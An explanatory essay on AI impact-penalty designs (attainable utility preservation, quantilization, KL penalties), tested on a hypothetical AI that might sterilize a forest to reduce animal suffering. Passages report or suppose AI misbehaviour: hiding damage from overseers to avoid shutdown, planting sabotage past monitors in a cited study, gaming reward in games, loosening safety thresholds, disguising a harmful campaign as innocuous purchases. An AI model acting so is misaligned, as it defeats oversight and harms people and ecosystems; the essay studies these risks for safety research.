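*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests, which grade an agent on its reward and on whether it avoids unnecessary side effects. The worlds follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Patterns of cells can persist, spread or collapse, and an agent can disturb them just by walking past, since cells next to it neither appear nor die. These worlds are closer to an ecosystem than any others in which researchers have tested AUP.

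*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Three rewarded the agent for maintaining gray cells in marked areas, and one for removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on the green cells, which the agent was supposed to leave alone. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 points.

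These worlds have billions of states, too many for an agent to learn goals that assign each state a random reward. The researchers let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained a small neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize that number, then 3.9 million learning the task under the penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of AUP left out SCALE and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals.

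The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain gray cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Slightly higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Maintain gray cells, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Maintain gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

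The researchers also trained an agent with a much simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting value. On the second and third tasks, this agent caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. On the last task, it wandered and usually earned nothing, because the yellow cells kept changing the world whatever the agent did. Forests also change by themselves, so AUP's success on this task is the most relevant result here.

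The size of the improvement is less certain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 27.8%. The researchers tested those agents in the same eight worlds used for training. When every episode took place in a new world, the best-performing version cut side effects by only about a fifth, with the same reward.

AUP also failed when the researchers changed either of two settings. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but here an agent with four goals instead of one earned less than a third of the reward and caused more side effects. With eight goals, it earned almost nothing. Turner and colleagues were surprised by this and had no firm explanation.

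In all four tasks, the green cells were merely in the way, and no agent received a reward for removing them. The tests therefore resemble the case of the AI that has to build a road past the frogs' pond. They provide little evidence about an AI whose reward depends on getting rid of the frogs.

### Larger tests since 2020

Nobody seems to have tried the original penalty on anything much bigger than SafeLife. The closest test is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of AUP's penalty but uses scores from other AI models in place of the agent's abilities.

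The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three possible fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model scored every fix for anything suspicious. The penalty was the total difference between a fix's scores and those of the least ambitious fix, which never contained a planted flaw. Without a penalty, the system chose a sabotaged fix 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With the penalty and a target of 5% sabotage, it chose a sabotaged fix exactly 5% of the time but solved only 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the least ambitious fix would have solved 12%.

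AUP's formula can therefore restrain a capable agent, though with considerable drawbacks. The result doesn't test Turner's premise, because the penalty no longer measures what the agent could do. Overman and Bayati's method also raises λ after something has gone wrong and lowers it after safe steps. They acknowledge that this is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If the agent's first mistake were to sterilize a continent, λ would rise only after the damage was done.

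Other researchers measure the side effects of current AI agents without considering the ability to pursue other goals. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change that the user hadn't authorized. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models. This is a sensible test for an office assistant, but it wouldn't count the loss of a forest if the user had authorized the AI to clear it.

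### Thirty goals and a forest

Applying the 2019 formula to the valley gives an uncomfortable result. Suppose, to use invented figures, the AI has thirty auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, so SCALE is 300. Three of these goals require living animals.

| Action | Effect on the auxiliary goals | PENALTY | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilize the forest | Three fall from 10 to 0 | 30 | 0.10 |
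| Build a wildlife vaccination network | All thirty rise from 10 to 12 | 60 | 0.20 |

The penalty for the helpful project is twice the penalty for the destructive one. AUP measures the AI's own abilities, and a vaccination network adds to them. Its depots, drones and refrigerated trucks can store or carry almost anything, so they help a little with every goal on the list. Sterilizing the forest affects only the three goals that depended on it. The calculation doesn't directly include the foxes' health or the frogs' deaths.

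The comparison assumes that the AI already has what it needs to sterilize the forest. If it had to build the same network first, 27 goals would rise by 2 and three would fall by 10, giving sterilization a scaled penalty of 0.28. If it could vaccinate the foxes by scattering bait from a truck it already owned, the penalty for vaccination would be close to zero. But vaccination is more likely to need lasting equipment, because it has to continue year after year, while sterilization needs to work only once.

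A gridworld experiment gives some evidence that a penalty of this kind can stop an agent from helping someone. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) placed a person inside a large vat on the agent's shortest route. With no penalty, the agent smashed the vat and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because the vat blocked its route. With a side-effect penalty based on randomly generated goals, it freed the person in 0.3%. The rate rose to 99.8% when the researchers added a separate reward for the person's situation. The penalty was the same whether the agent smashed the vat to save someone or for convenience.

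In the forest example, the number of goals that depend on the animals was an assumption. The species model can be used to calculate the effect of truly random goals. Suppose each goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to each of the 2^n combinations of species. An AI pursuing such a goal would steer the valley to the best combination it could still reach and keep it there. The best of M random rewards averages M/(M + 1), where M is 2^n for the intact valley and 2^(n−k) after k extinctions. Ignoring the time the AI needs to reach the best combination, the scaled penalty is the proportion by which this average falls.

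| Species lost, out of ten | Relative reachability | AUP with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.500 |

Random goals reverse the pattern. The AI can lose the frogs with almost no penalty, because one of the 512 remaining combinations will usually be nearly as good as the best of the original 1,024. The penalty becomes large only when few combinations are left, so it does little to protect the frogs, though it looks like a good way to protect the valley as a whole.

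Unfortunately, this protection shrinks as the AI gains options that don't involve the animals. Suppose it can also arrange its own machinery in 1,000 ways that don't affect them, and the random goals assign a separate reward to each pairing of an arrangement with a combination of species. Once the valley is empty, the AI still has 1,000 options, and the best of them is worth about 0.999. The penalty for eliminating all ten species therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

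Turner has conceded much the same point. In a comment on Krakovna's 2020 post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Turner imagined an AUP agent whose actions break vases half a world away, and wrote that the damage would "never show up in optimal value calculations". The SafeLife paper likewise mentions that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. The penalty would also miss damage to a nearby forest if none of the AI's auxiliary goals depended on it.

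One response is to measure people's abilities instead of the AI's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes its approach as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, and bases it on how many goals people can attain. The loss of a forest would then count if it stopped people from doing things they might want to do there, but the frogs would still count only to the extent that they affected human goals.

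### Whether elimination needs power

Turner's reply is that AUP is mainly meant to stop an advanced AI from seizing power. In the same comment under Vika's post, Turner distinguished this job from preventing unwanted side effects, such as broken vases or dead cats. Turner concentrates on power because, with a superhuman AI, preventing side effects is "a lost cause" unless someone has dealt with power first. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner asks whether people can build smart agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, even without a full solution to alignment.

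Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to what AUP measures. Suppose the AI took over a country's airfields and chemical plants, and this raised its attainable value for each of the thirty auxiliary goals from 10 to 20. The scaled penalty would be 1.0, ten times the penalty for sterilizing the forest. An AI that needed such control to empty the world's forests would therefore face a large penalty for acquiring it, even if none of its auxiliary goals involved animals.

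The AI would probably need that much control, because wild animals live almost everywhere, spraying whole continents would take enormous fleets, and governments would try to stop it. On this view, AUP would protect ecosystems from the worst outcome, even though it would do little to protect a single valley.

But some routes to elimination need much less. A sterilizing agent that spread by itself might require only one release, from a laboratory the AI already ran. People may also have already given the AI the means. AUP penalizes changes in ability compared with doing nothing, so an AI that already runs a national pest-control service isn't penalized for having its aircraft. Tomasik's preferred methods also include reducing plant growth, which an AI that advised on land use could encourage through a series of ordinary planning decisions. Since the penalty is lower for these routes, an AI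 trying to minimize suffering would have a reason to look for them.

Eliminating animals across the planet would eventually hurt the AI too. Farms would lose their pollinators, and the economy that supplies the AI's electricity and spare parts would suffer. The auxiliary values would reflect these losses, but would give less weight to later ones. The 2019 experiments used a discount factor of 0.996 per step. If a step were a day, a loss one year away would keep 23% of its weight, and a loss ten years away would keep less than a millionth. Those experiments lasted only 20 steps, so nobody was proposing that factor for forests, and a designer could choose a higher one.

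People's reaction could matter sooner. If they switched the AI off after finding the dead forest, it could no longer pursue any of its goals. Suppose the AI puts the chance of this at 50%. By sterilizing the forest, it would lose the three goals that need animals and, on average, half the value of the other 27, so the scaled penalty would rise from 0.10 to 0.55. This gives AUP an advantage wherever people watch over the forest, provided the AI looks far enough ahead to foresee the shutdown. But the AI would also have a reason to make sure nobody finds out, because that would bring the penalty back down to 0.10.

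### Auxiliary goals that mention the forest

Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a few goals related to the task might work better than goals chosen at random. They imagined training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. If it later got a more ambitious job, it would be careful with vases, floors and equipment because it had already learned how each affects what it can do. A forest AI could similarly learn to count frogs, treat sick foxes and keep each species breeding before anyone gave it a larger task.

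In the thirty-goal example, the penalty for sterilizing the forest is simply the share of the goals that need living animals.

| Auxiliary goals that need living animals | Sterilize the forest | Build the vaccination network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With six such goals the two penalties are equal, and with more than six the penalty for sterilization is larger. The penalty for the vaccination network is still 0.20 whichever goals the designer chooses, because the network makes the AI better at everything, including caring for animals.

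The wording of the goals matters as much as their number. An AI could still photograph frogs if it kept one in a tank, and it could keep an orchard productive by pollinating the trees with machines. Even with a goal like "keep frogs breeding in the valley", the penalty depends only on whether the AI could achieve it. As with relative reachability, an AI that kept a few breeding pairs in a shed could empty the valley with little penalty, because it could restock the valley later.

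A more direct method is to score the world itself. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five ranked objectives, which are to defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and, last, do its task. The low-impact objective adapts AUP. In its simplest form, the penalty is

(1/k) · Σ_i |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|

Here *k* is the number of auxiliary scores, and u_i(S) rates the state of the world S between 0 and 1. The AI calculates each expected score under its beliefs before acting, *b*, and after acting, *b*′. Nayebi's example scores measure whether the off-switch and the power supply still work, but a designer could just as well measure whether frogs are living wild in the valley.

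This closes the shed loophole, because frogs in captivity don't satisfy the score. A forest on the far side of the planet now counts as much as one next door, as long as the AI knows what its actions will do there. With one score for each of ten species, sterilizing the valley has a penalty of 1. Vaccinating the foxes has a penalty of 0, because every species is still present afterwards and the depots and drones don't count.

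Someone hoping to protect wildlife and still help it would want these results, but they depend entirely on the list. If the designer adds the rabies virus as an eleventh entry, a vaccination campaign that eliminates rabies from the valley has a penalty of 0.09. Nayebi sets the weights so that no task reward can make up for a failure of the low-impact objective, so even a penalty of 0.09 could rule out the campaign.

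## The case for limiting how hard an AI optimizes

Quantilization requires only a good model of what people ordinarily do, which almost never includes sterilizing a forest. It doesn't require a list of states, as relative reachability does, or a list of goals, as attainable utility preservation (AUP) does.

Jessica Taylor proposed the design while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the AI searches every possible strategy for the most profitable one, it may well find one that crashes the market. Such strategies are very rare among those people use. An AI that picked at random from the best 1% of people's strategies could still make money in the market and probably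 wouldn't crash it.

The announcement also describes an AI that lowers cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common. Killing every animal in the valley to end the foxes' suffering is similar. It satisfies the objective as written, but almost no forest manager would consider it a treatment.

### A cap on every plan

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal definition. In the valley, a *q-quantilizer* would choose a plan as follows.

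1. Start with a *base distribution*, D, which gives the probability D(a) that a human forest manager would choose each plan *a*.
2. Rank the plans by how well they score on the AI's objective.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the plans' probabilities add up to *q*. If *q* is 0.01, these plans make up the best 1% of what managers do.
4. Pick one of these plans at random, keeping their relative probabilities the same.

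Each included plan now has probability D(a)/q, except that the last one may have less, because sometimes only part of its probability fits. All other plans have probability 0. When *q* is 1, the AI imitates managers. As *q* approaches 0, it comes to choose the best plan that any manager might conceivably use.

If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan *a*, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. Now let c(a) be the harm a plan does that the objective overlooks, and assume that c(a) is never negative. The expected harm is

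E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ_a (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c]/q

A 0.01-quantilizer therefore does at most 100 times as much overlooked harm, on average, as a human manager, even if nobody knows what that harm is. A designer who forgot to mention frogs still gets some protection for them, provided that managers don't usually harm them. Carey compares the designer to a teacher, who can leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations include it.

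Among all methods that obey the same cap, the quantilizer also gets the highest expected score on its objective. If no plan can have more than 100 times its usual probability, the AI does best by giving the highest-scoring plans 100 times their usual probability and the rest zero.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the assumption that c(a) is never negative. Suppose 99% of managers' plans do 100 units of good that the objective overlooks, such as shading streams, and the other 1% do 9,900 units of harm. These effects average out to zero across the managers' plans. But if the harmful plans score highest on the objective, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them and does 9,900 units of harm. Carey proves that if the overlooked effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

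### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would eliminate an ecosystem. Under most objectives, such a plan might rank anywhere, and the quantilizer might never select it. But an objective of minimizing suffering ranks it at the top, so the quantilizer selects it as often as the cap allows.

| *q* | Chance of elimination per decision | Chance over 10,000 independent decisions |
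|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

A 1 in 10,000 chance of eliminating an ecosystem is reassuring if the AI makes one decision, but over 10,000 decisions the chance of at least one elimination is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If each decision concerns a different valley, the AI will eliminate one of the 10,000 valley ecosystems on average, but even one elimination is far too many if each decision concerns a continent. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over a series of decisions.

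The designer could have the AI sample a single plan covering all 10,000 decisions. But about 1% of managers' plans of that length would include an elimination, and those plans would score highest on the objective, so a 0.01-quantilizer would choose one of them 99.5% of the time. Setting *q* to 0.5 would cut the chance to 2%, but the AI would then be choosing from the better half of managers' plans, which is hardly more ambitious than copying the managers.

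An AI can also destroy a forest by repeating a plan that managers sometimes choose. Suppose managers clear 5% of a forest's remaining area about once in fifty years. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranked clearance highest could choose this plan every year, and after fifty years only 8% of the forest would be left.

### Clearance as an ordinary plan

People routinely clear forests. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025* estimates that the world lost 10.9 million hectares a year to deforestation between 2015 and 2025, down from 17.6 million a year in the 1990s. With about 4.14 billion hectares of forest in the world, the average hectare had about a 0.26% chance of being cleared each year.

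Suppose an AI decided separately whether to clear each hectare and used those figures as its base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the yearly chance of clearance to 26%, and half the world's forest would be gone in under three years. Land cleared for pasture or soya is still full of insects, but the AI's objective would favour the kinds of clearance that left the fewest animals.

A larger share of land-use plans could involve clearance. Suppose managers leave a valley alone 90% of the time, vaccinate the foxes 8% and clear the habitat 2%, with one plan in a million sterilizing the valley. Sterilization scores highest on the objective, followed by clearance and then vaccination.

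| *q* | Sterilize | Clear habitat | Vaccinate | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.0002% | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.002% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0% | 0% |

At *q* = 0.01, the cap on the probability of clearance is 0.02/0.01, or 2. No probability can exceed 1, so the cap rules nothing out, and almost the whole top 1% consists of clearance. A larger *q* makes clearance less likely, and the AI vaccinates most often at *q* = 0.1. But no setting brings clearance below the 2% that people already choose.

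The same base distribution would be harmless with a better objective. If the objective were the number of healthy foxes, vaccination would rank first and a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it every time. Quantilization protects the valley from plans that people rarely use, but the AI still needs an objective that ranks the bad plans people often use low enough to avoid them.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found a similar condition for agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then randomly picks one whose observed reward was above a threshold and stays there. A household robot's reward signal might be falsely high in the shower. If the shower is the only such place and many other states are also above the threshold, the robot will probably end up somewhere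 useful.

In the valley, most of the top scores would be false readings. Suppose suffering falls with each species lost in the ten-species model, and the agent accepts any state with two species or fewer. All 56 such states have lost at least eight species. Exploration would also be disastrous, because the agent couldn't restore the valley after sterilizing it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar help

Vaccinating foxes against rabies is ordinary in Europe, where authorities have scattered vaccine baits since 1978, so a quantilizer trained on their decisions could readily choose to do the same. Before then, they tried to control rabies by shooting foxes and gassing their dens, so a base distribution from 1970 would include those methods but not vaccine baits.

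The cap limits new beneficial plans as much as new harmful ones, because it depends on how often people choose a plan and not on the plan's effects. Suppose one plan in a million tries out a vaccine against the chytrid fungus, which has wiped out many frog populations. A 0.01-quantilizer would choose that plan at most once in 10,000 decisions, the same limit that applies to the sterilant.

Building the base distribution from the decisions of wildlife vets instead of land-use planners would remove most habitat clearance from it. Some elimination would remain, because people who manage wildlife also eradicate some populations, as when conservation agencies poison every rat on an island to save its seabirds. In the twentieth century, the United States eradicated the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living deer and cattle, by releasing sterilized flies until the wild ones died out. Many people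 who want to help wild animals would approve of that campaign. But if such campaigns are common in the base distribution, the cap will do little to stop an AI from using the same method on other insects.

Taylor also proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires the AI to have a low impact only in a particular domain. A designer could restrict the AI to ordinary treatment of habitats while leaving it free to invent medicines. It could then develop the frog vaccine without becoming more likely to clear the forest. However, someone would have to decide where medicine ends and habitat begins, and a self-spreading contraceptive for insects would be hard to classify.

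### Finding a base distribution

An AI could get its base distribution from a model that predicts what managers would do. A simple way to approximate a 0.01-quantilizer is to generate 100 plans from this model and choose the best. If one in a million of the model's plans involves eliminating an ecosystem, the chance that any of the 100 does is at most 1 in 10,000, the same cap as for the quantilizer.

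That figure depends on how accurately the model estimates the frequency of something people almost never do. A language model's training data may include a good deal of fiction and philosophy about ending life in the wild, which could inflate that estimate. If the model proposed sterilization once in 10,000 plans instead of once in a million, the chance per decision would rise to about 1%. Detecting the error would take records of many thousands of real decisions.

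Carey had too few records even for games. The experiments used three games in which the agent's score didn't match what the designer wanted. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward instead of moving forward. In the third, a pinball player could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

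Agents trained to maximize the score cheated in all three games. For example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on the higher-scoring human attempts did better than these agents at what the designer wanted. Compared with an agent that copied all the human attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, which had 380 recorded attempts, so the best 1% was about four.

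These results support quantilization over unrestrained optimization, but they give less reason to prefer it to imitation. Imitation would leave the forest's risk of clearance unchanged, while quantilization could raise it to as much as 100 times the usual level. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an introductory page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

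*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* rejects the argument that a capable AI would stop behaving like a quantilizer as it became more intelligent. The worry is that an agent that could identify the best plan might see picking at random from the top 1% as wasteful. The paper describes a mathematically principled kind of agent that would want to keep randomizing however intelligent it became.

A more practical worry is that an AI that only has to do well enough may build a maximizer, a system that optimizes as hard as it can, to do the job. According to MIRI's announcement, a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very rare in its base distribution. That was safer to assume in 2016, before people routinely gave planning tasks to AI agents. If 1% of ordinary plans put a maximizer in charge, a 0.01-quantilizer could choose one of those plans every time.

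### Aiming for a range

An *aspiration-based agent* tries to meet a target rather than get the highest possible score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent has no reason to look for the cheapest fruit. The paper's algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the target range, as long as the range is achievable and the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which no state recurs.

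The agent usually has many ways to meet its target. It can choose among them at random or favour safer actions. Dima and colleagues see random choice as a safety measure in itself, because a randomly chosen action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

In the forest valley, a target range of 9,400 to 9,600 units of suffering would allow vaccination, which leaves 9,500 units, and rule out sterilization, which leaves 500. It would also stop the AI from using a cheap new treatment that cut suffering in half.

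However, the range applies only to the *expected* total, so the AI can satisfy it with a lottery. The AI could take a 5.3% chance of sterilizing the valley and otherwise do nothing, which leaves suffering at 10,000. The expected total would then be 9,500, the same as for vaccination. The algorithm does mix actions that overshoot the target with actions that undershoot it. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring plans whose totals vary little, which would count against such a lottery. They also show how to set a separate limit on the probability of an undesired event. A designer could require that the valley have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its animals, but would have to think of that event in advance.

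Another of their proposed safety criteria would backfire in the valley. It has the agent prefer states with low *disordering potential*, a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or malfunctioned. In the species model, a valley with no species left has only one possible future, so its disordering potential is zero, which makes it as safe as a state can be by this criterion.

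### Staying close to a reference model

Language-model developers often use a milder restraint than quantilization. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. If P0 is the original model's distribution over actions and P is the new one, the further training aims to maximize

E_P[r] − λ · Σ_a P(a) · ln(P(a)/P0(a))

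where *r* is the reward and λ is the penalty weight. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much P differs from P0. The best distribution makes P(a) proportional to P0(a) · e^(r(a)/λ). Rare actions therefore start at a disadvantage, but a high enough reward can overcome it.

Suppose the reference model sterilizes the valley one time in a million and otherwise vaccinates. Making sterilization certain would add ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the divergence. Sterilization scores 9,000 units higher than vaccination, so it becomes the more likely choice when λ is below about 650. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, so a bigger lead on the objective wouldn't raise its cap on the probability of sterilization.

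In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso identified a more general weakness. It appears when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The model can then shift a tiny amount of probability onto actions with hugely overstated rewards. For example, raising an action's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 to the divergence. If that action's reward is a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward this way while being no more useful than the reference model.

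The reward models measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works much better. An objective that counts insects could easily have heavy-tailed errors. One plan may affect a thousand animals and another a trillion, so a mistake about whether beetles suffer could be trivial for the first plan and outweigh everything else for the second.

Training for a high average score also does little to control rare disasters. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets developers specify how much to improve any part of the distribution of outputs, including the worst few percent. This would help if the reward model gave an empty valley a terrible score. Under a suffering-minimizing objective, though, the empty valley would score among the best outputs, and nobody would think to correct it.

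### The price of restraint

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit optimization. For objectives that judge only outcomes, it identifies conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent is asked to reduce power cuts, most of which are protective shutdowns. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

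Their *Goldilocks' Law* is more encouraging. However little information the designer supplies, there is some objective and level of optimization at which the AI does better than behaviour chosen with no knowledge of the world or of people's preferences. The proof uses a penalty for straying from such uninformed behaviour. In the quantilizer example, vaccination similarly rose from 8% to 80% as *q* fell, then dropped to zero.

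The theorem shows that a good level of optimization exists, but a forest manager would still have to find it, and optimizing too hard could do permanent damage. The theorem also assumes a starting point of useless but harmless behaviour. Ordinary land use already includes clearance, so it is a worse starting point for wildlife. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restraint limits how much good an AI can do, and regard reducing risk without losing that good as an open problem.

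Google DeepMind has tested a restraint with a similar drawback. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues trained agents to optimize only one step ahead, while an overseer judged whether each step looked promising for the longer term. This prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary training had produced, even when the overseer couldn't recognize the cheating. But an agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a long plan whose early steps make no sense to the overseer. Such plans might include a sterilization campaign disguised as a series of odd purchases, but also a novel way to cure frogs.

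### Written guidance and the ability to stop

Developers of language models also rely on written instructions. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, told them to agree with users on acceptable side effects, minimize unexpected ones and look for ways to make their actions easier to reverse. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to take special care with potentially destructive actions and notes that the moment before such an action is usually the best time to stop and ask a person.

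A model that follows guidance of this kind could help test a new frog vaccine and still refuse to release a sterilant without approval, a distinction that a quantilizer can't make. The guidance offers less protection when a person has already approved the destruction. If a ministry asks for a plan to turn a forest into farmland, it has already agreed to the side effects, and the AI may see nothing to ask about. The guidance also works only if the model keeps following it throughout a long task.

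In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on long-running tasks modelled on biology and economics. Some tasks required keeping a quantity near a target, as a body regulates its temperature, and others required balancing several goals. The models often did well at first, then began to push one quantity ever higher and neglect the rest, and they usually didn't recover. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta call it strange that language models show the runaway behaviour once associated with simpler reward-maximizing agents.

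The tests used a simplified text format and models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how often the latest models would fail. But they show that a model can understand a target, meet it for a while and then overshoot. In a wildlife project, the danger would come late, after the work had been going well. For example, an AI might reduce a valley's mosquitoes to the level its managers had asked for and then keep spraying.

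## The objection that these designs protect harm already in nature

An impact penalty can lower an AI's score if it diverts a river and a herd of deer starves, but most versions don't penalize the AI if the same deer starve because the river dried up naturally. A quantilizer that copies forest managers will usually ignore the starving deer too, because the managers do. People who want to help wild animals object that such an AI accepts harm only because it was already there.

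The philosopher Oscar Horta (2018), in *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, counts hunger, thirst, disease, injury, bad weather, parasites and stress among these harms, and argues that people should reduce them whenever they can do so without causing more harm to others. People already do this on a small scale when they pull animals out of frozen lakes or raise orphans in rescue centres. *Should we intervene in nature to help animals* (2014), a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, notes that people have vaccinated wild animals against rabies and tuberculosis for decades. Horta's talk *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering* (2018) adds that the rabies programmes were mostly to benefit people and pets. Their success still suggests that people could run similar programmes for the animals' own sake.

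In *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen argues against treating harms differently because they are natural. He notes that disease, parasitism and hunger are bad even though they are natural, and that life-saving medicine is good even though it is artificial. On this view, a natural state of affairs is valuable only compared with the results of a botched intervention, so it loses that value once people know enough to intervene intelligently.

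### Careful help and depopulation

Horta and Johannsen agree with Tomasik that most wild animals die young and painfully, and that their short lives contain more suffering than happiness. They differ from him on what to do about it.

Horta wants more research and would start in places people have already transformed, such as towns and farmland. Johannsen argues that nobody should destroy habitat on purpose, because it is wrong to kill parent animals with good lives to prevent the birth of offspring that would have bad ones. Johannsen favours vaccine baits now and gene editing later, perhaps to dull the pain of newborn animals during the weeks when they are most likely to die. *Animal Rights and the Problem of r-Strategists* calls this position "fallibility-constrained interventionism", meaning that people should intervene only as far as their knowledge of ecosystems allows. Wild Animal Initiative,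 a nonprofit that promotes research on wild-animal welfare, considers contraception a promising tool.

These writers would object to sterilizing the valley as well as to neglecting it, but Johannsen's version of their view would be hard to give an AI. Johannsen also argues that *accidental* ecological damage might turn out well if it reduced the number of fast-breeding animals, and that this possibility is a reason to be less afraid of risk. The moral difference between this and Tomasik's proposal is intent. An objective that scores only outcomes can't represent that difference, and neither can relative reachability or AUP, which assign the same penalty to an accident and a plan with the same results.

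### What evolution arranged

Impact penalties assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Lindner and colleagues took this assumption from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), but that paper, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, makes a narrower claim about a robot that starts work in a place where people have been acting. If a busy room contains an unbroken vase, the people who use the room have probably been taking care not to break it.

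Natural selection largely shaped forests, and it favours whatever leaves the most surviving offspring. A pond full of dying tadpoles is a result of how frogs reproduce, so it doesn't show that frogs or anyone else are better off with the pond as it is.

Rejecting the assumption for forests has a drawback, however, as one of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows. They wrote an algorithm that infers what people want by working out which preferences would have led them to leave a place in its present state. In one test, the vase stood far from any route the resident would have taken, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about it, and the robot walked into the vase. Agents penalized for changing the room, or for making states unreachable, left the vase alone. In a forest that nobody has managed, an AI that relied only on signs of human preference would have no reason to spare either the parasites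 or the frogs.

Johannsen's point about botched interventions gives a better reason for caution in a forest, since it doesn't assume that anyone arranged the forest well. People understand ecosystems poorly, so a large change is likely to have effects they didn't expect. But this reason weakens as they learn more. It also gives little reason for caution to someone who thinks the average wild animal has a bad life, because on that view a mistake that left fewer animals would probably be an improvement.

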